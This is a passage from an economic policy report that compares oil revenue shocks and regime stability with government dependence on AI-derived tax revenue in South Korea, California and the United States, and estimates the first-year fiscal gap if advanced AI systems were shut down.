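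Their reply is convincing about the need for a control group but much less informative about a revenue collapse. Even if losing oil income had exactly the opposite effect of gaining it, a loss of $2,618 per person would raise the average score by only 1 to 5 points in five years.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. *Oil Price Volatility and Political Unrest* (Vadlamannati and de Soysa, 2019), for example, counts protests, which are far more common than coups or civil wars.

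| Study | Countries | Years | Possible cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 107 | 1960–1999 | oil wealth, booms and busts | regime failure, protest, civil war |
| Bazzi and Blattman | 118 | 1957–2007 | export prices | conflict, coups |
| Andersen and Ross | 163 | 1800–2006 | oil income per person | democracy score |
| Vadlamannati and de Soysa | 165 | 1980–2013 | oil price, foreign reserves | protest |
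| Andersen and colleagues | 132 | 1962–2009 | oil price, location of oil | armed conflict |
| Vlaskamp | 29 | 1980s | one long price slump | instability connected to oil |

Prices are a poor guide to revenue when export volumes change. A study of price shocks would record a boom for Iraq in April 2026, even though its oil revenue had collapsed. Bazzi and Blattman wrote in their appendix that government revenue data were too sparse for them to use reliably. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (Morrison, 2009) did measure revenue, and found that both democracies and dictatorships were more stable when they had more nontax revenue, whether from oil or foreign aid. But this finding also doesn't show what happens when a government suddenly loses revenue.

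Price falls may also affect existing wars more than the chance of new ones. When the oil price drops, a government already at war has less money for soldiers and weapons, but rebels do not necessarily take up arms because of the drop. This would explain why Bazzi and Blattman found some effect on the length of wars and none on their outbreak.

Savings complicate all these comparisons. Vadlamannati and de Soysa found that low oil prices led to more protests in producing countries, but that the effect depended on the size of the government's foreign reserves. They treat large reserves as a sign of prudent government. Prudent governments may also have fewer protests for other reasons, such as less corruption, so the reserves may not explain all of the difference in protests.

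Savings also delay the political damage, as they did in Venezuela before the riots of 1989. *Oil prices as a factor of socio-political destabilization of modern states* (Korotaev, Bilyuga and Zinkina, 2017) likewise links instability in exporting countries to prolonged price falls. A study that measured effects only one year ahead would miss much of this delayed damage. When Andersen and Ross looked five years ahead instead of one, their estimate of oil's effect on democracy grew almost fivefold.

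### How governments survive lost revenue

A government that can no longer pay everyone can shift the loss from people who could organise a coup to people who mostly could not. Vlaskamp describes how Cameroon, Congo, Gabon and Nigeria adopted IMF programmes in the later 1980s. They dismissed public workers, let services decline and introduced new charges, but did not dare to touch the privileges of senior officials. Selling state companies even gave powerful insiders a chance to buy them. Investment was also easy to cut, as in Saudi Arabia and Mexico.

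Protests after a revenue collapse can force a ruler to hold elections without removing him. Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, narrowly won in 1992 against a divided opposition. He then rebuilt his authoritarian system and was still in office in 2025. Gabon's Omar Bongo survived several coup attempts with help from his network of supporters and from France, and ruled until he died in 2009.

The army usually matters most, because a government can survive large protests if soldiers are willing to suppress them. Paying officers well gives them a reason to stay loyal, but it also keeps the army strong enough to take over. Loyalty also depends on more than pay. *Petro-states, oil shocks, and regime change* compares Venezuela, which became more authoritarian after the 2014 oil price collapse, with Ecuador, which tried to become more democratic. It attributes the difference partly to how united the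 hardliners were and how far the military and paramilitary forces reached into society.

Emigration can also help a government stay in power, as it did in Venezuela. The economist Albert Hirschman described leaving and protesting as alternatives in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which suggests that an open border makes unrest less likely. But he later pointed out that in East Germany in 1989, seeing so many people leave encouraged others to demonstrate. Emigration probably helps a regime more when people leave over several years than all at once.

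### How much the risk rises

No study reliably estimates how much a revenue collapse raises a government's risk of losing office. The nearest figure comes from Brausmann and Grieg's *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2023), which found that large oil and gas discoveries reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50%. If losing the resource simply reversed this, the risk would be 1.4 to 2 times as high (1 ÷ 0.7 and 1 ÷ 0.5). An autocrat with a 5% chance of falling each year would then have a 7 to 10% chance, and the chance of falling within three years would rise from 14% to between 20 and 27%.

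A price collapse may not simply reverse the effect of a discovery. After a discovery, a government can expect decades of income, whereas a price collapse may be temporary, and a government that loses revenue still has the army and savings it built up earlier. But people may react more strongly to losing a salary or subsidy than they did to gaining it.

These figures are also of little use for judging democracies, where a government can lose office without any unrest. Trinidad's ruling party lost the 1986 election after 30 years in power. *The Political Costs of Oil Price Shocks* (2022) found that the reverse shock, a rise in the price of imported oil, reduced leaders' chances of re-election in democracies but not in autocracies. Autocracies protected drivers from higher fuel prices, which increased their debt and reduced their reserves. Norway, the only rich democracy among Vlaskamp's 29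 countries, had no major instability in the 1980s.

The evidence is consistent with a revenue collapse having almost no effect on the yearly risk that a government falls, or with it roughly doubling that risk. The higher figure is more plausible for a poor country that depends on oil and has few savings. Even if the risk doubled from 5% to 10% a year, nearly three quarters of governments would still be in power three years later.

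## What governments earned from AI in 2026

By 2026 a few governments had a windfall from AI like the ones oil booms bring. Roughly a sixth of South Korea's national tax revenue that year came from soaring chip profits, driven largely by demand from AI data centres, and from the accompanying stock market boom. About a tenth of California's revenue probably came from rising technology shares. The American federal government earned much less relative to its size, and economists disagree about whether AI will help or hurt its budget in the long run.

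### How AI income reaches a treasury

AI-derived revenue is public revenue that would not exist without AI. Governments receive it in several ways, some of which depend heavily on share prices.

| Source | What the government collects | What the revenue mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | corporate tax | sales and prices of chips and AI services |
| Salaries and bonuses | income and payroll taxes | jobs and bonuses |
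| Stock awards | income tax when staff receive shares | share prices |
| Capital gains | tax when investors sell at a profit | share prices and how many people sell |
| Share trading | a small tax on each sale | share prices and trading volume |
| Public stakes | dividends, and gains if the government sells | profits and share prices |
| Data centres | local property tax | the value of buildings and equipment |

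Suppose a technology company owes an engineer 1,000 shares worth $100 each, and the state's income tax rate is 10%. The state collects $10,000 when the engineer receives the shares. If the price doubles before then, it collects $20,000 for the same work. Revenue from capital gains taxes swings even more. An investor who bought a share at $80 and sells it at $100 pays tax on a gain of $20. If the price had been 20% lower, at $80, the state would have lost a fifth of the tax on the engineer's shares but all of the tax on the investor's gain.

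Property tax is steadier, because a data centre is still there after share prices fall. Fortune (2026) reported that Loudoun County in Virginia lowered the tax burden on residents in 2025, partly because of revenue from data centres. Government shareholdings can expose even an oil state to AI. Norway's oil fund owns a small part of most large listed companies, including the chip designer Nvidia.

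Treasuries do not usually record AI revenue separately, so any figure for it depends on an estimate of what they would have collected without the AI boom.

### South Korea's chip windfall

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are two of the world's three largest makers of memory chips, which AI data centres use in large numbers. In September 2026 South Korea's finance ministry estimated that the two companies' combined operating profit would rise from 91 trillion won in 2025 to 638 trillion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The ministry raised its forecast of national tax revenue for 2026 to 478.6 trillion won ($353 billion), compared with 373.9 trillion in 2025. The table's 2025 figures for individual taxes are calculated from the ministry's growth rates.

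| Trillion won | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 84.6 | 136.4 | 51.8 |
| Individual income tax | 130.4 | 152.4 | 22.0 |
| Value-added tax | 79.2 | 89.0 | 9.8 |
| Other taxes, including on share trading | 79.7 | 100.8 | 21.1 |
| **Total** | **373.9** | **478.6** | **104.7** |

Corporate tax accounts for only half of the increase. Income tax revenue also rose because chip workers and bank staff received large bonuses and Samsung planned a special dividend. Heavy share trading in the first half of the year more than doubled revenue from taxes on share sales.

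The two chipmakers' profits rose sevenfold, but corporate tax rose by only 61%, partly because South Korean companies pay some of their tax in August and the rest the following spring. Much of the tax on 2026 profits therefore arrives in 2027. At the top national rate of 25%, the tax on a profit of 638 trillion won would be up to 160 trillion won, although tax credits and taxes paid abroad would reduce it. *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026) reports that the government expects 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax in 2027. That would exceed income tax revenue for the first time since 2012.

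South Korea's government measures the windfall as domestic tax revenue above the level it would have reached by growing at its ten-year average of about 6% a year, according to Jun (2026), in *Korea set to draw up 'super budget' of over $578 bil*. For 2027 it put this "windfall revenue" at 158.5 trillion won, or 27% of the 584.4 trillion in national taxes it expects. That is close to the 163 trillion won by which expected revenue exceeds the 421.1 trillion projected for 2027 in the government's 2025–2029 fiscal plan. If total tax revenue had grown by 6% in 2026, it would have reached 396 trillion won, so the windfall that year was about 82 trillion, or 17% of total tax revenue.

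These figures are only a rough guide to AI-derived revenue. They include some revenue that has little to do with AI, such as tax on bank bonuses and on chips for phones. But they leave out whatever AI was already adding to revenue in 2025, and the ten-year trend includes earlier chip booms.

Such revenue can also fall quickly. South Korea's corporate tax revenue dropped 40% when the chip market slumped, from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024. The government has struggled to predict both slumps and booms. Its September revenue forecast for 2026 was 63.2 trillion won higher than the forecast in that year's supplementary budget. Korea Pro's *South Korea's tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (2026) described much of the gain as cyclical.

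### How much of it South Korea is spending

On 2 December 2026 South Korea's parliament passed a 2027 budget of 825 trillion won, 13.3% more than the original 2026 budget (Lee, 2026, *Korea passes record W825tr budget as chip boom lifts tax revenue*). Even the government's slightly smaller proposal would have increased the budget at the fastest rate on record (Choi, 2026, *Korea plans record W821tr budget on chip tax windfall*). Choi also reported that tax revenue would rise 49.8% in 2027 compared with the original 2026 budget, but the rise is 22% compared with the September forecast.

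Some of the new spending will be hard to reverse. *借半导体红利重注AI！韩国820万亿预算落地，创历年来最高支出增速* (赵) reports that civil servants will get a 3.9% pay rise, the largest since 2011, and that the state will hire 3,851 more. The government's proposal also raised support for young people, including for housing and childcare, by 53.5% to 43.3 trillion won, according to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026). It nearly doubled funding for chips, data centres and robotics, to 21.3 trillion won. That may strengthen the industries that produced the windfall, but it also makes future revenue depend more on them. The government plans to spend 1,005.2 trillion won in 2030, a further rise of about 7% a year from the new, higher level.

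South Korea is also saving much more of its windfall than many oil exporters did. The government proposed putting 162.3 trillion won into a new Future Fund. It would spend 45.4 trillion in 2027, use 12.5 trillion to reduce borrowing, and hold 104.4 trillion in reserve for years when tax revenue falls short. Another 39.2 trillion won from 2026 tax receipts above the official forecast should bring the fund to 201.5 trillion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

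The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. The compromise lets the government adjust up to 20% of the fund's spending without parliament's approval, down from the 30% it had proposed, and use surplus money to redeem bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Critics had called the reserve a slush fund. Lee Tae-suk of the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, told a forum that the fund could protect long-term projects from sudden cuts but might give officials too much discretion.

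The opposition's point about debt has merit, because the government will still issue new bonds while it fills the fund, and it expects national debt to reach 1,734.1 trillion won in 2030. As with the oil funds of Ghana and Trinidad, some of the savings will in effect be borrowed. But money in a fund is easier to use in an emergency than money already spent on repaying debt, because a government that has repaid debt must find lenders when it needs the money again.

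### California's dependence on share prices

California collects most of its AI windfall through income tax, which supplies around 60% of its general fund, the main account for state services. The state taxes high earners heavily and treats capital gains like wages. According to CalMatters, Chas Alamo of the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimated that stock pay at large technology companies produced about 10% of the income tax that employers withheld from pay in 2025, up from just over 6% three years earlier.

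Alamo's sample included Nvidia, Google, Meta and Broadcom, but also companies such as PayPal and Apple, whose share prices depend less on AI. The estimate leaves out private AI companies and the tax that investors pay when they sell shares. The 10% figure could therefore be higher or lower than AI's real share of withholding.

The state's total income tax revenue gives a broader estimate. It grew by nearly 50% in three years, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), and the office later described this growth as double the historical norm. At half that yearly pace, revenue would have risen by about 23%. The difference is a little under a fifth of current income tax revenue, or about a tenth of the general fund. This probably overstates AI's effect, because the three years began after a fall in share prices and some of the growth was a normal recovery.

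Alamo said the extra money came from "a relatively small number of employees". California's wider economy was not booming. Its unemployment rate was 5.6% in September 2025, the highest of any American state, and technology companies were cutting jobs.

In May 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration raised its revenue estimate for three budget years by about $16 billion, almost entirely because of higher expected income tax revenue and enthusiasm about AI. His budget still relied on roughly $20 billion from reserve withdrawals and suspended deposits, and on $4 billion of new borrowing. Under his May proposal, general reserves would fall from $47 billion in 2024–25 to just under $20 billion in 2026–27. Analysts urged lawmakers to add $20 billion to reserves instead, and warned that a repeat of the dot-com crash could cost the state $100 billion.

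California's final budget, which Newsom signed in June, depended largely on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health services, especially for undocumented immigrants, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). The state used much of its windfall to keep paying for existing services it could not otherwise afford, whereas Saudi Arabia in the 1970s had spent its boom money partly on construction it could later stop.

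By November, analysts at the California Legislative Analyst's Office thought the boom was slowing and looked like a speculative bubble. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) forecast less revenue than recent tax collections suggested, to guard against a fall in share prices. It projected a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28, rising to about $15 billion a year from 2028–29, or $35 billion if the market crashed in 2027. Gabe Petek, who heads the office, said that closing even the $15 billion gap would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, or adding a tax larger than the existing surcharge on top earners.

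The $15 billion deficit does not depend on a crash. California has already committed the extra money, so it needs share prices to keep rising just to put off its budget problem. The warning about a bubble may prove wrong. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has rejected the idea, though he has an obvious interest in doing so.

### Why AI growth may bring Washington little

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, projected how AI would affect federal taxes in 2030. Rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above the official baseline, according to their findings quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Iselin & Nunn*. The Congressional Budget Office expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times that gain. Slow AI growth would hardly change revenue, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*.

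The gain is small partly because AI may move income from workers to the owners of companies. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, while companies pay 21% on profits and investors pay at most 23.8% on long-term gains. Investors also pay nothing on a gain until they sell, and much of their wealth is in tax-advantaged retirement accounts and charitable endowments. Iselin and Nunn calculated that the revenue gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their 2026 share of national income.

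Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the tax rate on capital income from AI. They began with a rate of about 10% on new investments that earn a normal return. For existing assets and unusually high profits, they combined the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% tax on capital gains:

1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28%

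They assumed that half of AI's capital income would be of each kind, which gives 19%, and lowered the result to 15% to allow for tax evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% in federal taxes on all their income. Using that as a rough tax rate for well-paid workers, the effect of AI on revenue is:

change in revenue = 15% of new capital income − 10.9% of income that moves from wages to capital

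If AI adds $100 billion to capital income without reducing wages, the government gains $15 billion. If AI also shifts $50 billion from wages to profits, the gain falls to $9.5 billion. Revenue falls once the amount leaving wages exceeds about 1.4 times the new income. The loss would be smaller if AI mainly replaced low-paid workers, who pay less tax.

Dynan and colleagues then projected federal debt over 30 years. In the official forecast it rises from 101% to 175% of GDP.

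| What AI does | Extra productivity growth a year (points) | Fall in number of workers | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all incomes in proportion | 0.5 | none | 136 |
| Raises only the incomes of the richest fifth | 0.5 | none | 126 |
| Does the same, and many workers struggle to find new jobs | 0.5 | 2% | 126 |
| Permanently replaces many workers, and all gains go to owners of capital | 1.0 | 6% | 126 |

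Doubling productivity growth would not reduce debt any further if owners of capital received all the gains. If well-paid workers shared in the gains, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

Even the improvement in the table comes mostly from an assumption about spending. When all incomes rise in proportion, debt ends up 39 points lower. Higher revenue as a share of GDP contributes only 2 of those points, while 30 come from assuming that spending on pensions, health care, defence and other programmes grows more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt this would happen, because Congress has usually kept much of this spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

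### Could AI reduce tax revenue?

AI-derived revenue includes the taxes that AI companies, their staff and their shareholders pay, but doesn't subtract the taxes a government loses when AI replaces other workers. Price and Suresh (2026) examined that loss in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They simulated an economy in which AI displaces 10% of workers and one in which it displaces all of them. They varied whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost.

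If a few companies control AI, most of the wages it replaces become profits. Price and Suresh found that corporate tax rates would then have to roughly double to match the tax on wages. If AI is cheap and widely available, competition lowers prices and leaves the government little profit to tax. Even if displaced workers found jobs with similar pay, the government would temporarily lose revenue as it does in a recession.

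Price and Suresh point out that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024, and they treat both as taxes on labour. This overstates how much federal revenue depends on labour, because individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and the profits of many small businesses. A boom in AI shares would therefore increase revenue from individual income tax.

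ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that government revenue would fall only if workers' share of income dropped sharply and stayed low for years. It considers this unlikely because displaced workers usually find other jobs. Past experience supports that reasoning, but it is weaker evidence if AI could also do the new jobs.

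The RAND and Yale results are compatible. Iselin and Nunn expect AI to add enough new income to make up for the lower tax rate on it, while Price and Suresh show what happens if lost wages are the larger effect. Government spending may also rise. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) includes a projection that federal debt would be about 100% of GDP in 2035 if AI raises productivity and people keep working, but 108% if many leave the workforce and each receives $5,500 a year in support.

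### Which governments depend on AI now

The table compares the estimates. The South Korean and Californian figures include some revenue from causes other than AI.

| Government | Year | Estimated windfall as a share of revenue | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2026 | 17% of national taxes | higher spending and savings |
| South Korea | 2027 budget | 27% of national taxes | higher spending and a large reserve |
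| California | 2025–26 | about 10% of the general fund | existing services |
| United States | 2030, rapid AI growth | about 3% of federal revenue | no specific use |

South Korea depends on AI the most. The share of its revenue that comes from AI is still far below the 90% that Iraq got from oil, and unlike Iraq, it is putting much of the money into a large savings fund. California gets a smaller share of its revenue from AI but is less able to absorb a loss, because it has spent down its reserves during the boom. Taiwan may be exposed in a similar way to South Korea, since its largest company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

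The American federal government does not yet depend on AI for much of its revenue. The Yale estimate implies baseline federal revenue of about $6.5 trillion in 2030. To supply a tenth of that through corporate tax alone, AI companies would need taxable profits of about $3.1 trillion a year. Taxes on stock pay and capital gains would reduce the profits needed, but the AI industry would still have to be far larger, or taxed more heavily, for the federal government to become as dependent on it as South Korea is.

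## What a government would lose if AI were shut down overnight

No government appears to have published an estimate of what an AI shutdown would do to its budget, so any figure has to rest on assumptions. A rough calculation puts the first-year gap at 5 to 23% of revenue for the US federal government and 13 to 36% for South Korea. A state that got 60% of its revenue from AI would lose much more, leaving it closer to Iraq's position in 2026. Official scenarios for a crash in AI shares provide a partial check on these numbers.

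### A formula for the first-year gap

Suppose that every country halts its advanced AI systems on the same day and keeps them off for a year. A government that makes no cuts and raises no taxes then has a gap of:

first-year gap ÷ revenue = s + e × g × (1 − s) + b

- s is the share of revenue that comes from AI, all of which the government loses.
- g is the fall in GDP in the rest of the economy.
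- e is how strongly other revenue follows GDP. If e is 2, a 3% fall in GDP reduces other revenue by 6%.
- b is extra spending, such as unemployment benefits and bank rescues, as a share of revenue.

This is the whole fiscal gap if the budget was balanced before the shutdown. Any existing deficit would add to it.

It is easy to count the same loss twice. The profits that South Korea's two big chipmakers expect for 2026 equal nearly a quarter of the country's 2025 output. Including those profits in g would add about 20 points to the formula's result for an industry whose taxes are already in s. Tax on gains in AI shares also belongs in s, while tax on gains in other shares belongs in the second term.

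The assumption that every country acts together matters most for South Korea, which sells most of its AI chips abroad. South Korea would lose little by switching off only its own AI systems, but it could lose much of its windfall if the United States halted its data centres.

### How far the economy and other revenue might fall

The IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, with AI investment offsetting the energy shock from the Middle East war (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). A shutdown would stop much of that investment.

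A shutdown would also destroy wealth by lowering share prices. In January 2026 the IMF put the value of American shares at 226% of GDP, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% fall would destroy wealth worth about 45% of GDP. If people spent 3 cents less for each dollar they lost, a typical estimate, spending would fall by about 1.4% of GDP. Foreigners own some of the shares, so part of this cut would happen abroad.

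The IMF's scenario for a moderate fall in AI shares lowers global growth by only 0.4%. The American economy shrank by about 4% in the financial crisis of 2008–09. A range of 1 to 5% for g in the United States covers most outcomes between a mild correction and a crisis slightly worse than that one. A higher range, 2 to 6%, seems reasonable for South Korea because chipmaking supports so many other businesses there.

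Over many years, tax revenue grows at about the same rate as GDP, so e is close to 1. In a crash, profits and capital gains fall much faster than GDP, so e is higher. American federal revenue fell by about 17% in the 2009 budget year, partly because Congress had cut taxes. A range of 1 to 3 for e covers both a mild recession and a financial crisis.

### The United States

The Yale projection of rapid AI growth gives s a value of about 3% for the United States in 2030. If extra spending is 1 to 5% of revenue, the low and high cases are:

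0.03 + 1 × 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.05

0.03 + 3 × 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.05 = 0.23

Federal revenue would be about $6.7 trillion, so the gap would be between $0.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The government already expects to borrow $2.2 trillion that year.

In the high case, lost AI taxes account for only 3 of the 23 points. Most of the rest is ordinary recession damage. The Yale figure compares the whole budget with and without rapid AI growth, so it already subtracts the wage taxes lost to AI. AI companies, their staff and their shareholders would therefore pay more than 3% of revenue.

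### South Korea

South Korea's share has to be worked out from its chipmakers' taxes. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are keeping Korea afloat* (2026) quotes KB Securities analyst Jae Gyun Lim, who calculated that a combined operating profit of 500 trillion won would bring in about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027. At the same rate, the 638 trillion won in profit that the finance ministry now expects for 2026 would bring in 159 trillion won.

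The government's forecast implies a little less. Park reports that it puts corporate tax at 216.7 trillion won in 2027. If all other companies pay about 77 trillion won of that, as in Lim's estimate, the two chipmakers would pay 139 trillion won.

Bonuses add some income tax. Lim estimated that SK hynix bonuses of 16 trillion won would bring in about 6 trillion won in income tax. If both companies paid bonuses at the same share of profit, a combined profit of 638 trillion won would lead to about 19 trillion won in income tax on bonuses. Together, these estimates put the two companies' contribution at 145 to 178 trillion won, or roughly 160 trillion.

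That is 27% of the national taxes South Korea expects in 2027, but a smaller share of its total revenue. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026), taxes brought in 385.0 trillion of the 605.4 trillion won the government received in the first nine months of 2026. Social insurance contributions make up much of the rest. If this other revenue continues at the same rate, total revenue in 2027 will be about 880 trillion won.

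The chipmakers might keep some of their profits after a shutdown, since phones and computers need memory chips too. But AI data centres compete with phone makers for the same factory capacity, which also raises the price of chips not used for AI. If the two companies' profits fell back to their 2025 level of 91 trillion won, they would be 86% lower than the companies expect for 2026. Profits could fall further, because a shutdown would leave the companies with new factories and too few buyers. Both lost money on memory chips in the glut of 2023.

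| Share of chip profit that needs AI | Tax lost (trillion won) | Share of national taxes | Share of all revenue (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 14% | 9% |
| 70% | 112 | 19% | 13% |
| 90% | 144 | 25% | 16% |

The tax loss figure excludes taxes linked to share trading. These brought in 17.8 trillion won more in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and some of that increase would also be lost.

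If s is 9 to 16%, the first-year gap is 13 to 36% of revenue, or about 113 to 318 trillion won. The top figure is probably too high, because social insurance contributions depend on wages, which fall less than profits in a crash.

### States that live on AI

No government got most of its revenue from AI in 2026, but one might in future if AI did much of the work and the state taxed it heavily. The table includes two imagined states, one that gets 60% of its revenue from taxing AI and one that gets 90%, the share that Iraq got from oil. For both states, g and b range from 3 to 10%, on the guess that an economy built around AI would suffer more without it. In all four cases, e ranges from 1 to 3.

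| | s | g | b | First-year gap (% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2030 | 3% | 1–5% | 1–5% | 5–23 |
| South Korea, 2027 | 9–16% | 2–6% | 2–5% | 13–36 |
| Imagined state | 60% | 3–10% | 3–10% | 64–82 |
| Imagined state | 90% | 3–10% | 3–10% | 93–103 |

The gap can exceed 100% of revenue because the state loses nearly all its income and also has new bills to pay. The 3 to 10% range for g may be too low for these states, since many of their companies might be unable to operate without AI. But the state that gets 90% of its revenue from AI has so little other revenue that even a 30% fall in the rest of its economy would add only 3 to 9 points to the gap.

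### Which assumption changes the result most

The next table shows how many percentage points each assumption adds to the gap when it rises from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at their midpoints. The Yale projection gives a single value for the American s, 3%, so the table uses a range from 3% to 6%. For the imagined state, s ranges from 50% to 70%.

| | United States | South Korea | State at 60% |
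|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of revenue (s) | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Fall in the rest of the economy (g) | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| How strongly revenue follows GDP (e) | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Extra spending (b) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The estimate of what the United States would lose depends more on the size of the recession than on AI's share of revenue, so a better count of the tax AI companies pay would do little to narrow it. For South Korea, three assumptions matter about equally. In a state that already depends on AI for revenue, that share matters more than anything else, as oil's share did for Iraq.

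### How long savings would last

The months-of-cover measure used for Iraq and its neighbours also applies here. If the imagined states had saved half a year's revenue, the one at 60% could cover its gap for seven to nine months and the one at 90% for about six. To cover its gap for three years without cuts, the state at 60% would need savings of about two to two and a half years' revenue.

South Korea's buffer depends on when the shutdown happens, because most of the money for its planned Future Fund is not due until 2027. At the start, the fund would hold only about 39 trillion won from 2026 receipts, enough for six weeks to four months. If the rest arrived and the government spent only what it has planned for 2027, the fund would hold about 144 trillion won, enough for five to fifteen months. The fund is also meant to pay for investment, so it may hold less when the government needs it.

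But South Korea would have some warning. *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) reports that corporate tax receipts were 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier at the end of July 2026, and 51.9 trillion won higher by the end of September. Nearly all the gain arrived in those two months, when companies made their interim payments. *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (Jun, 2026) had reported in August that the two chipmakers' earnings would add more than $35 billion (about 47 trillion won) to government revenue, which fits this jump.

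If AI stopped in January 2027, South Korea's chipmakers would still owe tax that spring on their 2026 profits. The government's largest loss of revenue would come in August, when the chipmakers would have little profit to report. South Korea might therefore have seven months to prepare, compared with the roughly two months Iraq had between its last normal exports and the loss of its income. Taxes on share trading, however, would fall at once.

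The United States has no savings fund. The Treasury has recently kept around $850 billion in cash, which would cover the 2030 deficit, including the new gap, for three to four months. In practice it would borrow, so it would depend on lenders. South Korea would also borrow, and has more room to. The IMF expected South Korea's debt to reach 63% of GDP by 2031, compared with 142% for the United States.

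### What official crash scenarios suggest

The most detailed scenario for losing an AI windfall comes from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, which in November 2026 modelled a share market that peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027. Annual deficits would exceed $30 billion. Reserves and borrowing would not be enough to cover them, and the state would almost certainly need large, lasting spending cuts or tax rises within a couple of years.

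The office expected deficits of about $15 billion a year even without a crash, so the crash accounts for roughly half of the total or slightly more. But the office's no-crash forecast was already cautious, so the fall from boom to bust is larger than the difference between the two forecasts.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office warned in May that a repeat of the dot-com bust could cost the state $100 billion, but it did not say over what period. For comparison, it cited the much milder market fall of 2022, after which income tax revenue came in $65 billion below estimates over two budget years. If the $100 billion also covers two years, California would lose about $50 billion a year, or 20% of its general fund revenue of $245 billion.

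That would be in line with earlier busts. State revenue fell by 18% in 2001–02, 17% in 2008–09 and 21% in 2022–23, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Losing $100 billion in a single year would cut revenue by 41%, about twice the worst of these falls.

A revenue loss of $50 billion a year can produce deficits of little more than $30 billion, because the state constitution ties school funding to revenue. When revenue falls, the amount the state must spend on schools falls too, so schools bear some of the loss. The reserves of just under $20 billion in the governor's May plan would cover a deficit of $35 billion a year for about seven months. Budgetary borrowing was already close to $30 billion.

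The formula gives a revenue loss of 11 to 24% for California, using the American ranges for g and e and an AI share of about a tenth of revenue. The official scenario falls in the upper half of that range. A 20% loss with a 5% fall in GDP requires an e of about 2.2, and a milder recession requires a higher e. In 2001–02 the American economy barely shrank, yet California lost 18% of its revenue, because its income tax follows share prices much more closely than it follows GDP. The high values of e therefore seem more realistic for any government that relies on taxing share gains.

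The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* of April 2026 estimated how public debt would be affected if doubts about AI's productivity caused American shares to fall by 20%, about half as much as in the dot-com crash, and made borrowing harder around the world. It used a measure called "debt-at-risk", the level that debt has only a 5% chance of exceeding three years later, according to the IMF's model. Global debt-at-risk would rise by 2.4% of GDP, from about 117%. It would rise by 3.5% of GDP in advanced economies and by 0.6% in emerging and developing ones.

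The rise in advanced economies averages about 1.2% of GDP a year over three years. The formula's range for the United States is 5 to 23% of federal revenue, or about 1 to 4% of GDP, in the first year. The IMF scenario is near the bottom of that range, as expected for a fairly mild crash. But the comparison is loose, because debt-at-risk describes how bad the worst outcomes become and does not forecast government borrowing.

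### Why a shutdown could be worse than a crash

After the dot-com crash, websites kept working and bankrupt companies' cables still carried traffic for their new owners, but an AI shutdown would stop the services themselves. A bank that had replaced its call centre with AI would have nobody to answer the phone, and a software company might miss deadlines for months. Unlike a crash, which is a price shock, a shutdown is a volume shock, and higher prices for AI services would not help a company that is not allowed to sell them.

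Government offices could have the same problem. Tax authorities could probably still collect most payroll tax with ordinary software in 2026, but an agency that later handed its checks and payments to AI might be unable to send out bills or benefits. If the United States failed to collect its non-AI taxes for one month, it would be short about 8% of a year's revenue, more than twice what it would lose in AI taxes over a whole year by the formula. It could collect most of the money later, but pensioners and soldiers would need to be paid on time.

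Lenders might also react differently to a shutdown than to a crash, after which they can expect share prices and tax revenue to recover eventually, as they did in California. Recovery from a shutdown depends on whether the government allows AI to run again, and a government that has called AI too dangerous may find it hard to promise a date. If the halt is permanent, lenders have to judge whether the country can repay them from its remaining taxes alone.

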